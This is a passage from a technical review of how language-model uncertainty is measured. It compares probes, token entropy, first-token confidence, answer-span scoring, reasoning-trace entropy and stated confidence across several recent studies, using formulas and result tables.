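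One part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They sorted answers by whether the probe's verdict flipped, then reported that its probabilities moved a lot in the flipped group and little in the other, which the sorting nearly guarantees. Two other tests are more independent. In the first, they took correct answers and replaced the key words of each question with those of another question, so that the answer no longer fitted. The probe's verdict flipped much more often for question-anchored answers than for answer-anchored ones. In the second, they deleted the question and ran the model on the answer alone. The probe's predictions changed substantially for question-anchored answers and hardly at all for answer-anchored ones.

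A probe can sometimes make the same prediction without the question. Luo and colleagues found that question-anchored answers tended to involve well-known facts, while answer-anchored answers were less accurate and tended to involve less popular subjects. This may explain part of the answer-anchored signal. Models make more mistakes about obscure people and places, so a probe could do fairly well by learning to associate obscure names with errors, whatever the question.

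Luo and colleagues trained a second set of probes that predict from the activations which pathway is in use. By combining probes specialized for each pathway, they raised AUROC by up to 10% over competing methods. If the link to knowledge holds in general, a more capable model should have more question-anchored answers, because it knows more facts. The best position to probe could then stay at the answer tokens while the source of the information changed. Testing this would require models that differ in little besides size.

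### The objection to reading the last token

Many probes read only the final token of a statement, such as the full stop in "Boston is in the US." Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that this assumes the network carries any signal from "US" to the full stop intact. They also object to reading any fixed position, because nobody knows in advance which token will be informative.

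Their own probe examines every token. It treats a statement as a bag of tokens and assumes that at least one token in a positive example, such as a true statement, carries the signal. A first classifier finds the highest-scoring tokens in these bags. Those tokens are marked as positive if they also come from the part of the statement that determines whether it is true, such as "Latvia" in a sentence about where Riga is. A second classifier then learns from the individual tokens with these labels.

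Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad tested 16 open models on statements about city locations, medical treatments and word meanings. They found that common probes gave no reliable direction for truth that transferred between settings, and in some settings did worse than asking the model. But their own method also adds a third category for statements the model does not know to be either true or false, and changes how the probe expresses its confidence, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of token position. The statements also follow fixed templates, which makes it easier to mark where the decisive part begins than in free text, where someone has to find it first.

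The results of Orgad and colleagues are a better guide to how much performance a probe loses by reading the last token, because their probes differ only in the position they read. The loss was substantial in most of their comparisons, but almost zero for Llama on TriviaQA.

### The first token of a short answer

For questions with short answers, the first token may be enough. Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows*, take the 100 most likely candidates for the first content-bearing token, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, and compute the entropy $H$. First-token confidence is

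$$\varphi_{\text{first}} = 1 - \frac{H}{\log 100}$$

This measure is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 candidates are equally likely. For the earlier distribution over Sydney, Canberra, Melbourne and Perth, which has an entropy of 1.60 bits, it is 0.76.

They compared it with agreement among samples, using instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model answered 1,000 questions from PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects, and 1,000 from TriviaQA. To measure agreement, they sampled ten more answers per question and recorded the share that matched the original in meaning, in full wording, or in the first word alone. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three models.

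| Signal | PopQA | TriviaQA | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token confidence | 0.875 | 0.764 | 0.820 |
| Agreement in meaning | 0.839 | 0.748 | 0.793 |
| Agreement in full wording | 0.834 | 0.748 | 0.791 |
| Agreement in the first word | 0.802 | 0.703 | 0.752 |

First-token confidence beat agreement in meaning among sampled answers by a statistically significant margin in only three of the six combinations of model and dataset, and Gabriel and Wang claim only that it matches the sampling method. First-token confidence requires generating one answer instead of eleven. The two signals also overlap a good deal, with correlations of 0.54 to 0.76, and combining them raised AUROC by an average of only 0.021 over first-token confidence alone.

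The last row of the table suggests that part of the advantage comes from precision. First-word agreement measures almost the same part of the answer as first-token confidence, yet its AUROC is 0.068 lower. Ten samples can give only eleven different scores. If the chance of repeating the first word is 95%, all ten samples will agree about 60% of the time, and if it is 99%, about 90%. Many questions therefore get the same top score even though their underlying probabilities differ. Drawing more samples might narrow the gap, so the result does not show that the first token contains more information than the distribution of meanings.

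Gabriel and Wang also did not test the probability of the complete answer, so their results do not show that the first token is a better signal than the rest of the same answer. Their method depends on the answer starting immediately. The rule skips spaces, punctuation and prefixes such as "Answer:", but as they describe it, it would count "The" in "The capital is Canberra" as the first content-bearing token. It could also miss uncertainty that appears later in a name. For example, a model may give "John" a high probability but split the next token between "Adams" and "Quincy".

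For probes, by contrast, Orgad and colleagues found that the last token of the exact answer worked better than the first. The two results are compatible because the best position depends on whether one uses entropy or activations, even within one answer from one model. Entropy at a position reflects how uncertain the model is about which token to write there. Once a model has written the first part of "Canberra", the rest is nearly certain whether or not Canberra is right, so entropy drops. A probe at the end of the name can use activations that take in the whole answer.

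### What each aggregate does to the signal

Suppose that only one token in an answer of $n$ tokens is informative, and that its entropy is higher by $\Delta$ on average when the answer is wrong. Every token's entropy also varies for unrelated reasons, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$. Averaging shrinks the gap to $\Delta/n$, but shrinks the unrelated variation only to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If the values are independent and normally distributed, the mean has

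$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2n}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\Delta = 1.5\sigma$, the AUROC is 0.86 for the informative token alone, 0.63 for the mean over 10 tokens and 0.54 over 100. Real entropies are neither independent nor normal, so these numbers are only a sketch, but they show how a long answer can bury a perfectly good signal.

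The maximum avoids this dilution but cannot distinguish a doubtful fact from a free choice of words. Suppose each token has a 1% chance of being a point where several phrasings are equally good and entropy is high. A 50-token answer then has a 39% chance of containing at least one such point, and a 500-token answer has a 99% chance. Nearly every 500-token answer therefore has a high maximum, whether it is right or wrong. The lowest token probability has the same problem.

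The maximum can still work well when the most uncertain token is also the one that determines whether the answer is correct. This may partly explain why it did so much better than the mean for Llama 3.1 8B on MATH in Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's results, since choosing the wrong method can ruin a solution. Length may also have helped, because a longer solution has more tokens that could raise the maximum.

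The sum can rank answers differently from the mean only when the answers differ in length. When wrong answers are longer, as they probably were for GPT-OSS 20B on MATH, the sum helps identify them even if the token values contain no information about correctness.

### Names and dates in long answers

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so one score for the whole text is of limited use. *Hallu Entity* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) labels the individual parts of 157 biographies written by GPT-3.5. An existing dataset had already split each biography into short factual claims and marked them true or false. GPT-4o matched these claims to words in the original text, and the researchers checked and corrected the matches. This gave 18,785 "entities" (meaningful units such as "American" or a date of birth), of which about 15% were false.

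Yeh and colleagues then ran the biographies through seventeen models and recorded the probability and entropy at each token. They scored each entity by averaging over its tokens. Scores based only on token probability or entropy flagged too many true entities. Two methods that also use context, SAR and Focus, did better. SAR gives a token more weight if removing it changes the meaning of the sentence. Focus adjusts each token's uncertainty using the surrounding text and passes uncertainty from earlier tokens on to later ones.

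The false alarms probably occur because specific information is hard to predict even when it is true. After "born in", dozens of towns are plausible, and a model whose training data didn't mention the person will give each of them a low probability. Most entities are also true, which increases the share of alarms that are mistaken. An average biography has 120 entities, of which 18 are false. A detector that catches 15 of the 18 and wrongly flags 30% of the other 102 would raise 46 alarms, two thirds of them mistaken.

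Specific words were also more often false, so uncertainty about them is partly justified. The share of words that were part of a false entity was 31% for proper nouns and 36% for numbers, but only 12% for prepositions and similar words. This share also rose within a sentence, from 9% in the first six words to 36% in the last six. A score could therefore gain some accuracy just by flagging names, numbers and the ends of sentences.

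The context-aware methods also have problems. SAR missed many false names. Removing either "Santa" or "Cruz" from "Santa Cruz" leaves the sentence very similar to the original, so SAR gave both words little weight. Focus reduced overconfidence late in sentences but sometimes penalized true statements there. In biographies where fewer than 10% of entities were false, every method had an F1 score of only about 0.2. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of errors caught.

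### Reasoning traces

When a model reasons before it answers, the long reasoning text largely determines the answer. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Uncertainty Quantification with Attention Chain*, compared scores over the answer with scores over the whole response in nine instruction-tuned models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. They tested the models on GSM8K, MATH and BBH, a collection of 23 difficult tasks in logic, mathematics and common sense. They computed entropy only over the whole response, so only the probability scores allow a direct comparison between answer and response. The table gives average AUROCs.

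| Signal | GSM8K | MATH | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability, answer | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Mean token probability, whole response | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Joint probability, answer | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Joint probability, whole response | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Mean entropy, whole response | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| Summed entropy, whole response | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.64 |

Joint probability, like a sum of log-probabilities, depends on length. The whole response looks better than the answer span on the two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH, when scored by joint probability. Li and colleagues attribute the advantage of unnormalized scores to wrong responses being longer, and find that it shrinks where lengths are more balanced, as on BBH. Mean probability is therefore the fairer comparison here. It favours the answer span by about 0.05 on MATH and BBH, and the two are equal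 on GSM8K.

The answer's probability is nevertheless a very poor measure of confidence after reasoning. Li and colleagues balanced their samples so that half the answers were right, and the mean probability of the answer tokens had an ECE of 0.494 on GSM8K. That is what one would expect if the models gave almost every answer a probability near 0.99. Once a model has written that the total is 42, it will repeat 42 with near certainty whether or not the calculation was sound. The probability of the answer $a$ given only the question $x$ would require a sum over every possible line of reasoning $r$:

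$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(a \mid r, x)\,P(r \mid x)$$

There are far too many lines of reasoning to add up, so Li and colleagues approximate the sum. They trace the model's attention back from the answer to the tokens that influenced it most, keep at most ten, and consider likely alternatives to each. This improved calibration, reducing ECE to between 0.24 and 0.34 depending on the benchmark, but it did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better. AUROC was 0.70 on MATH, below the 0.74 for the answer tokens alone, and on the other two benchmarks it was within 0.01 of the AUROC for the answer tokens' joint probability.

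Another approach is to find the step where the reasoning goes wrong. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on AMC and AIME math competition problems. The researchers split each solution at its paragraph breaks and had Gemini 3 Pro judge whether each segment was valid given what came before. People checked the labels. An error begins where an invalid segment follows a valid one.

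Mean entropy rose sharply in the segments where errors began, compared with nearby segments, and was higher in invalid segments overall. More than 85% of these errors began within the first 30% of the solution. This partly reflects how position is measured, because wrong solutions tend to continue long after the error, which makes it look earlier as a fraction of the total. In 43.5% of the solutions, only one segment was invalid. Averaging over the whole solution would mix that segment's entropy with the entropy of many coherent steps built on its mistake.

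Zhu and colleagues also restarted the model from the last valid segment before each error. In more than 20% of cases, at least one new attempt reached the right answer, so at least some errors came from the path the model happened to take. This fits the idea that high entropy marks a real choice between continuations.

Aligning entropy with known errors shows only that errors tend to come with entropy spikes. Spikes are useful for detecting errors only if they are rare elsewhere, and reasoning contains many harmless choices that may also cause them, such as which case to consider first. The results also come from a single small model, and small models may be uncertain where larger ones are not.

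Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling over Perception*, average the entropy of a fixed number of the most uncertain tokens in a trace. This measure, which they call critical-token entropy, is a compromise between the mean and the maximum over all tokens. They use Qwen3-VL 4B and 8B, which answer questions about images and can zoom in on parts of them, so the uncertain tokens may include the coordinates of the region to inspect. Traces with lower critical-token entropy were more often correct and more often inspected the right part of the image.

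Jiang and colleagues also replaced critical-token entropy with five other scores in the same system. Average accuracy was 88.4% with critical-token entropy and 87.5% to 87.8% with the alternatives, which included the probability of the final answer and the mean token probability. This lead is small, though they call their score uniformly the most reliable. On one of the six test subsets, a single question changes accuracy by about 1.3 percentage points. The score also depends on length more than they suggest, because a long trace has more tokens to choose from, so its most uncertain tokens will tend to be more uncertain than those of a short one.

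### Finding the answer span, and what happens when this fails

Every span-level result requires a method for finding the span. Orgad and colleagues prompted an instruction-tuned model with a few worked examples to extract the exact answer, and used their formal definition only to check the results by hand. Li and colleagues told some models to put the final answer in a box, a standard mathematical format that software can easily find. They excluded responses from which they could not extract an answer.

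An extractor can choose the wrong words or the wrong occurrence of the right words. In "Sydney is the largest city, but the capital is Canberra", a poor extractor might return "Sydney". If the model then writes "So the answer is Canberra", the entropy at the second "Canberra" would be very low because the model is repeating an answer it has already given.

Random errors weaken the signal in a predictable way. Suppose that for a fraction $e$ of answers the extractor returns a score that has nothing to do with the answer, as if drawn at random from the scores of the other answers. An AUROC of $A$ then becomes

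$$A' = 0.5 + (1-e)(A - 0.5)$$

If extraction fails for 10% of answers, a true AUROC of 0.85 appears as about 0.82. This error is tolerable when comparing two positions whose AUROCs differ by 0.1, but it matters when the failure rate differs between models. If extraction fails for 20% of a small model's answers and 2% of a large model's, a true AUROC of 0.85 in both would appear as 0.78 and 0.84. The answer span would seem more informative in the larger model only because that model followed the answer format more reliably.

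Discarding failed extractions avoids the random scores but changes the sample. Rambling or incomplete responses are probably the hardest to extract an answer from and also more likely to be wrong. A signal tested only on the remaining answers may perform better or worse than it would in use.

### Limits on conclusions about size

Orgad and colleagues, and Gabriel and Wang, tested only models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Their results show that position matters at that size, but not whether the best position would be the same at 1 billion or 70 billion.

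Yeh and colleagues tested a wider range and report that model family and size had little effect compared with the choice of method. They used the same biographies for all 17 models, so differences in what the models would have written cannot explain the result. But GPT-3.5 wrote the biographies, so the experiment measures how improbable another model's text is under each model. A model's uncertainty about its own statements could change with size in a different way.

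Li and colleagues report that more accurate models had higher calibration error under their attention-based method, with an average correlation of 0.76. Some of this correlation may come from their samples, which contained equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always gives a confidence of 0.9, while another is right 60% of the time and always gives 0.6. Both are perfectly calibrated on the full set of questions, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero. If half of the sampled answers are wrong, the first model's ECE becomes 0.4 and the second's only 0.1, so the more accurate model looks worse calibrated.

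A change in writing style can also look like a change in where the signal is. If a larger model gave the same answers with more explanation, the extra tokens would dilute the whole-answer mean, which would appear to lose its signal even though the answer token remained just as informative.

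## Stated confidence and token probability compared on the same answers

A model states its confidence as a separate number or phrase about its answer, so nobody has to search for the informative tokens. Users can also read it without access to token probabilities. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2023 about whether stated confidence is a better signal than token probabilities, partly because they measured the two in different ways.

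### Ways of asking for confidence

The simplest way to get a model's stated confidence is to ask for an answer and a probability in one reply. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tried this and several variants on ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B. In some variants, the model gave its probability in a second turn or offered up to four guesses, each with a probability. In others, it chose from a list of phrases ranging from "almost certain" to "almost no chance".

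Tian and colleagues turned the phrases into numbers using a survey of 123 people. They also tried assigning each phrase the model's accuracy when it used that phrase on a separate set of questions. For ChatGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, the second method cut ECE from 0.306 to 0.125, but that improvement came from the answer key, not from what the model wrote.

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* used a second pass over each reasoning trace to rate confidence from its hedging language. These ratings had an AUROC of 0.68 in mathematics, 0.72 in other sciences and 0.68 in the humanities, the lowest of six methods in all three. Asking the model for a numerical confidence with its answer scored 0.73, 0.77 and 0.70. Hedges may do worse because a model can express doubt about a step and then resolve it.

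Stated numbers have their own problem, which is that they bunch together. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), nearly all the values from Gemma 3 4B were at the top of the scale. Their AUROC was 0.554, compared with 0.701 for the entropy of the model's output in a single pass. One way to recover finer differences, which *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tests, is to stop the model after it has written "0." and read the probability $P(d)$ of each possible next digit:

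$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right)$$

Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 for two answers. The digit 9 has a probability of 0.98 for the first answer and 0.6 for the second, with the remainder on 7 in both cases. The formula gives scores of 0.946 and 0.87, so it separates two answers with the same stated confidence. But it needs token probabilities, so it loses the main practical advantage of stated confidence, which can be read from the text alone.

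### Why early comparisons disagreed

Tian and colleagues found that stated confidence was usually better calibrated than "label probability", the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. On TriviaQA, ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.140 with label probability and 0.068 with stated confidence, which fell to 0.054 when the model considered four guesses. They used label probability because most of the services they used did not provide token probabilities, so the paper did not measure token probabilities, although it is often cited in arguments about them.

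The advantage was also mostly one of calibration. Llama 2 70B's stated confidence had less than half the ECE of its sample frequencies on TriviaQA (0.071 against 0.151) but ranked answers worse. Their ranking measure was the area under a curve of accuracy against the share of questions answered, on which stated confidence scored 0.793 and sample frequency 0.865. (This area depends on overall accuracy as well as ranking, so it isn't comparable with an AUROC.)

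Later studies reached other conclusions. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) cites one that found token probability better for less common questions, and another that found agreement among samples better than stated confidence. It reviews fifteen comparisons from twelve studies. In nine, researchers measured token probability under a prompt that did not ask about confidence, and in six, under one that did. Kim and Kang had to infer the type of prompt in four comparisons because the studies did not fully specify it. The studies also used different models and questions, so the review alone can't show that the prompts caused the disagreement.

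### The same answer in three contexts

Kim and Kang therefore ran an experiment in which only the measurement changed. They used five instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and four sets of questions: TriviaQA, TruthfulQA, SciQ (science exam questions) and four subjects from MMLU, a broad exam benchmark. Each of the 20 combinations of model and question set had 734 to 1,155 answers. The prompt asked for a guess, as short as possible, and the probability that it was correct.

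They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. They then placed the answer after three different texts and computed its token score, the geometric mean of the probabilities of its $L$ tokens:

$$c_{\text{tok}} = \exp\!\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{t=1}^{L}\log p(y_t \mid \text{context},\, y_{<t})\right)$$

In the bare context, the user's turn contains the question followed by "Answer:", and the model's turn starts with the answer. In the "Answer:" slot, "Answer:" moves to the start of the model's turn, before the answer. In the "Guess:" slot, the user's turn contains the full confidence prompt and the model's turn starts with "Guess:", after which the model originally wrote the answer. The table gives means over the 20 settings.

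| Signal | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score, bare context | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, "Answer:" slot | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, "Guess:" slot | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence has a clearly higher AUROC than the token score in the bare context and a somewhat lower one in the "Guess:" slot. The token score's AUROC was higher in the "Guess:" slot than in the bare context in all 20 settings. Rescaling the scores cannot change AUROC, so the context must have changed how the token score ranked the answers.

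For a metric $M$ and a context $X$, Kim and Kang define the gap between the signals, and the shift in that gap, as

$$g_X = M(c_{\text{stated}}) - M(c_{\text{tok}}^{X}), \qquad \Delta g = g_{\text{Guess}} - g_{\text{bare}}$$

The ECE gap between the two signals shifted by an average of 0.287 in absolute value between contexts, compared with an average gap of 0.304 in the bare context. The AUROC gap shifted by 0.189, compared with 0.145. On each metric, the better signal changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only changes where the 95% intervals excluded zero in both contexts. Without that requirement, the count for AUROC rises to 13.

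The average ECE of the token score does not show this shift. It is almost the same in the bare context and the "Guess:" slot, although the errors are in opposite directions. In the bare context, the mean token score was 0.149, and the score was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 settings. In the "Guess:" slot, the mean was 0.732, and the score was above accuracy in all 20. For a model that is right 44% of the time, the first mean is about 0.29 too low and the second is about 0.29 too high.

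Which context gives better calibration therefore depends on accuracy. The token score was better calibrated in the "Guess:" slot in 8 of the 10 settings with accuracy above 50%, and in none of the settings with accuracy below 50%. If a larger model gets more answers right than a smaller one but its token scores stay around 0.73, its ECE in the "Guess:" slot can be lower even if its scores are no better at picking out errors.

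### Which part of the prompt matters

To find out what caused the change, Kim and Kang added the parts of the confidence prompt one at a time and scored the same answers after either "Answer:" or "Guess:". The table gives the mean AUROC of the token score.

| Text in the user's turn | "Answer:" | "Guess:" |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.549 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.722 | 0.719 |
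| Confidence prompt without the request for a probability | 0.742 | 0.759 |
| Full confidence prompt | 0.709 | 0.757 |

Most of the improvement comes from telling the model to give only a short guess. Asking for a probability does not improve the ranking after "Guess:" and slightly worsens it after "Answer:".

The likely reason is that a chat model often replies to a bare question with a full sentence. The probability that it opens with "Canberra" then depends partly on how likely it is to skip "The capital of Australia is", which has little to do with whether Canberra is correct. Kim and Kang do not attribute the shift to any single part of the prompt, but two of their results fit this explanation. The mean token score after "Answer:" rose from 0.185 to 0.562 once the prompt asked for a short guess. In a multiple-choice version, where both contexts asked for only a letter, the AUROC gap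 shifted by just 0.043 on average, and the signal with the higher AUROC never changed.

The main result is less dramatic than it first looks because a bare question is a poor context for scoring a very short answer. When the comparison starts from the short-guess instruction instead, moving to the "Guess:" slot shifts the gap by only 0.113 in ECE and 0.050 in AUROC, and the intervals don't support a change in which signal is better. But the bare question and the short-guess instruction are both "a prompt that does not ask for confidence", so if a paper describes its prompt only this way, readers can't tell whether to expect an AUROC near 0.55 or near 0.72.

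The token score also works best in the prompt that produced the answer. Kim and Kang generated a second set of answers with the short-guess instruction and scored them in three contexts. Token AUROC was 0.775 in the short-guess prompt, 0.730 in the "Guess:" slot and 0.573 in the bare context. A model that picks the most likely token at each step produces an answer that suits its prompt, and that answer's probability tends to be lower in other contexts.

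A more serious mistake is to use the token probability of the dataset's reference answer and compare it with a correctness label for the model's own answer. In the "Guess:" slot, this raised token AUROC from 0.757 to 0.783, but only because the score uses the answer key. For example, if the model answered "Sydney", the probability of "Canberra" is likely to be low, which reveals the error. Nobody could compute that score without already knowing the right answer.

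### What the stated number responds to

Kim and Kang also tested stated confidence separately by placing an answer of their choice after "Guess:" and letting the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, which accepts several names for the same thing, the model gave the standard name for a correct answer 0.114 more confidence than the first listed alternative. Replacing the standard name with another model's wrong answer lowered confidence by only 0.074, so the wrong answer received slightly more confidence than the alternative name for the correct one.

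Across all the datasets, a correct answer received on average 0.056 more confidence than a wrong answer to the same question. It received less in 22% of pairs and the same in 46%. Most of the questions were hard, because a pair requires a question that another model got wrong, and the models' own accuracy on these questions was only 24%. A model that doesn't know the answer has no good way to recognize it, so the test shows little about stated confidence on questions the model can answer.

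These small differences are consistent with an AUROC of 0.702 because that figure compares answers to different questions. The models gave their own correct answers an average confidence of 0.913 and their own wrong answers 0.813. On questions a model got wrong, its confidence in its own answer and in the correct one differed by only 0.008. Stated confidence therefore seems to depend more on how answerable the question looks than on whether the particular answer is right. This resembles the probe signal that Orgad and colleagues found at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. Stated confidence still depends partly on the answer, since answers taken from unrelated questions received an average of only 0.183.

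### Larger models and the reporting checklist

The context shift persists in larger models. The average AUROC shift was 0.269, 0.295 and 0.288 for Qwen2.5 with 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, and 0.202 for Ministral 3 14B, compared with 0.189 in the main experiment. Token AUROC rose in every setting. The 72B model answered only 250 questions in three of its four datasets, so small differences between sizes mean little. Still, there is no sign that the measurement is more robust in larger models.

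In base models, the shift was smaller and token AUROC rose in only 9 of 20 settings. However, three of the five base models often did not follow the requested format, and Kim and Kang could use only 12% to 37% of the questions for those models.

Other measurement choices mattered less than the context. Requiring answers to match the reference exactly, rather than just contain it, changed the ECE gap by 0.181 in the bare context but by only 0.005 in the "Guess:" slot. Using the first token's probability instead of the geometric mean changed the gap by about 0.05 to 0.06, and using a different ECE estimator changed it by at most 0.027.

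In their checklist, Kim and Kang ask authors to give the prompt and decoding method that produced each answer, and to confirm that the token score and the label both describe the model's own answer. Authors should also print the full scoring context, including the template that separates the user's turn from the model's, and show where the answer starts. They should explain how they combined token probabilities, how they graded answers and how they estimated ECE. They should report a ranking metric beside ECE and give paired intervals for the gap. If they ask a model to rate a supplied answer, they should state the answer's source and exact wording.

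They advise reading the token score in the context where it will be used. A model deciding whether to give its own answer should use the token score from the prompt that produced that answer. A threshold or calibration curve from another context will not work. All this evidence comes from short English answers given without prior reasoning, so it may not apply to the long traces of reasoning models.

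### Overconfidence and missing numbers in small models

In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) varied the question prompt instead of the scoring context, giving open models of 1 to 8 billion parameters five versions of each prompt. In a follow-up turn, they asked the models to state their confidence as a decimal. Their main confidence analysis covers five instruction-tuned models from different developers.

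On MMLU-Pro, a difficult exam benchmark with ten options per question, the five models were right 16% to 29% of the time. Their average stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy, and 25 to 60 points above the confidence from their token probabilities. Expected calibration error was 0.61 to 0.78 for stated confidence and 0.09 to 0.50 for token probability. Token probability still had the lower error for every model when the models were asked for a percentage instead of a decimal.

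On easier benchmarks, stated confidence and token probability usually had nearly the same ECE, and sometimes stated confidence had the lower one. We would expect this if stated confidence barely changes with difficulty. A model that always states 0.9 is off by 0.05 when it is right 85% of the time and by 0.65 when it is right 25% of the time. ECE doesn't measure whether stated confidence was still higher for correct answers than for wrong ones.

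Some replies contained no confidence number that the software could read. With one prompt wording, Mistral 7B gave a readable number in only 0.2% of replies on a sentiment task, 0.6% on news classification and 4.6% on a test of logical inference. With three other wordings, the share ranged from 29% to 100%. Averaging over the wordings would give 60% to 70% and hide the near-total failure of one.

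Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any combination of model, dataset and prompt in which fewer than 80% of replies had a readable number. This is sensible, because the readable replies may not be typical of the rest. But it means a published ECE can cover only the prompts for which a model usually gave a readable number. On MMLU-Pro, each model's average comes from only two or three prompt wordings.

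Grading errors can distort the evaluation of both signals. When one prompt told the models to reason before answering multiple-choice science questions, measured accuracy fell from 80% to 14% because the grading software read only the first character of each reply. Searching the same replies for the final answer brought measured accuracy back to 76%. Comparing confidence with the original labels would have falsely shown extreme overconfidence.

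Token confidence on multiple-choice questions also depends on whether it is defined as the raw probability of the chosen letter or as that probability divided by the total probability of all the valid letters. For Mistral 7B on one version of the sentiment task, ECE was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 after the division. This is probably because most of the probability was on words that would have begun an explanation, as in Kim and Kang's bare context.

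Larger models were not reliably less sensitive to prompt wording. Among ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters, the correlation between size and the spread in accuracy across prompts ranged from -0.24 to 0.47 depending on the benchmark and was never statistically significant.

### How closely the two signals agree

Neither experiment measured whether stated confidence rises and falls with token probability from one answer to the next. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 30 models from the LLaMA, Mistral and Qwen families. The models answered questions from eight classification tasks, most with no more than 200 questions each, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. The researchers compared each rating with the probability of the chosen option.

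The average correlation between stated confidence and token probability across individual questions was 0.135. Averaging each signal over each combination of task, model and prompt raised the correlation to 0.48, but this figure is misleading because instruction-tuned models had higher values of both signals than base models, so combining the two groups creates an upward trend. Within the instruction-tuned group, the correlation was -0.005.

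A correlation of 0.135 does not mean that either signal is useless. Suppose the two have nothing in common except that both are related to correctness. Their correlation with each other is then the product of their correlations with correctness:

$$\rho_{\text{stated, token}} = \rho_{\text{stated, correct}} \times \rho_{\text{token, correct}}$$

If both factors are equal, each is about 0.37. That corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.71 if scores are normally distributed and there are equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Two signals can therefore agree this little while each separates right from wrong answers fairly well, in which case combining them would be worthwhile. The real signals may not satisfy these assumptions, but the example shows why low agreement is poor evidence about either signal's quality.

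Bunching also reduces the correlation. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a lossy channel, in which many internal states lead to the same number. Larger base models gave more varied stated values and showed a higher correlation. In instruction-tuned models, the correlation stayed flat or fell with size, partly because option probabilities in the larger ones were often close to 1. The spread of the scores could therefore explain most of this pattern, without any change in how faithfully stated confidence reflects a model's uncertainty. A regression that controlled for spread partly supports this, although size retained some association with the correlation.

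The researchers also added criticism, praise or irrelevant text before the question. All three raised stated confidence and weakened its correlation with token probability. Telling the model that its stated confidence should reflect its final-layer probabilities didn't significantly improve the correlation.

Translations allow stated confidence and token probability to be compared on single words. *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues* (Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense, 2026) used human annotations of errors in translations from English into five languages by two open models, Aya23 and Llama 3 70B. It compared token probability and entropy with five ways of asking the model about its confidence, such as requesting a number for each word or a list of doubtful passages. The prompts did not tell the model that it was rating its own translation.

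Every method was weak at finding wrong tokens, with average F1 scores of 0.10 to 0.17, compared with about 0.05 for random labels. Stated methods did significantly better than probability and entropy in 5 of the 10 combinations of model and language, and neither probability nor entropy beat all the stated methods in any combination. This comparison slightly favours stated confidence because it sets the best of five stated methods against the best of two others.

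Entropy had the lowest ECE, at 0.05 to 0.06, but this too is weak evidence. Judging by the random baseline, only about 5% of tokens were wrong, so a method that gave every token full confidence would have scored about the same. Correlations between stated and internal signals never exceeded 0.19 and were sometimes negative. Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the internal signals also reflect the choice between synonyms. The stated confidence scores were also coarse. All were multiples of 0.1, and at least 97% of Aya23's were multiples of 0.2.

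### Combining stated confidence with repeated answers

*How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* gives better evidence that stated confidence adds something to another signal. It covers three models, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3 30B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, on 17 tasks. Each model answered a question up to eight times and stated its confidence each time. The combined score is

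$$\mathrm{SCVC} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{SC} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{VC}$$

where SC is the share of samples that gave the most common answer and VC is the average confidence stated in those samples. The table gives mean AUROCs.

| Signal | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
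| Agreement | 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Combined | 2 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Combined | 8 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Two samples with the combined score did better than eight with either signal alone. The weights hardly mattered, as long as neither was zero.

Part of the gain probably comes from breaking ties. Two sampled answers can only agree or disagree, so many questions get the same agreement score. If the samples agree on 95% of the questions where the chosen answer is right and 65% of those where it is wrong, AUROC is only 0.65, because most pairs of questions are tied. Stated confidence can rank the questions within each group. But ties don't explain the whole gain, because adding stated confidence still raised AUROC by 0.06 to 0.09 with eight samples, which allow more levels of agreement.

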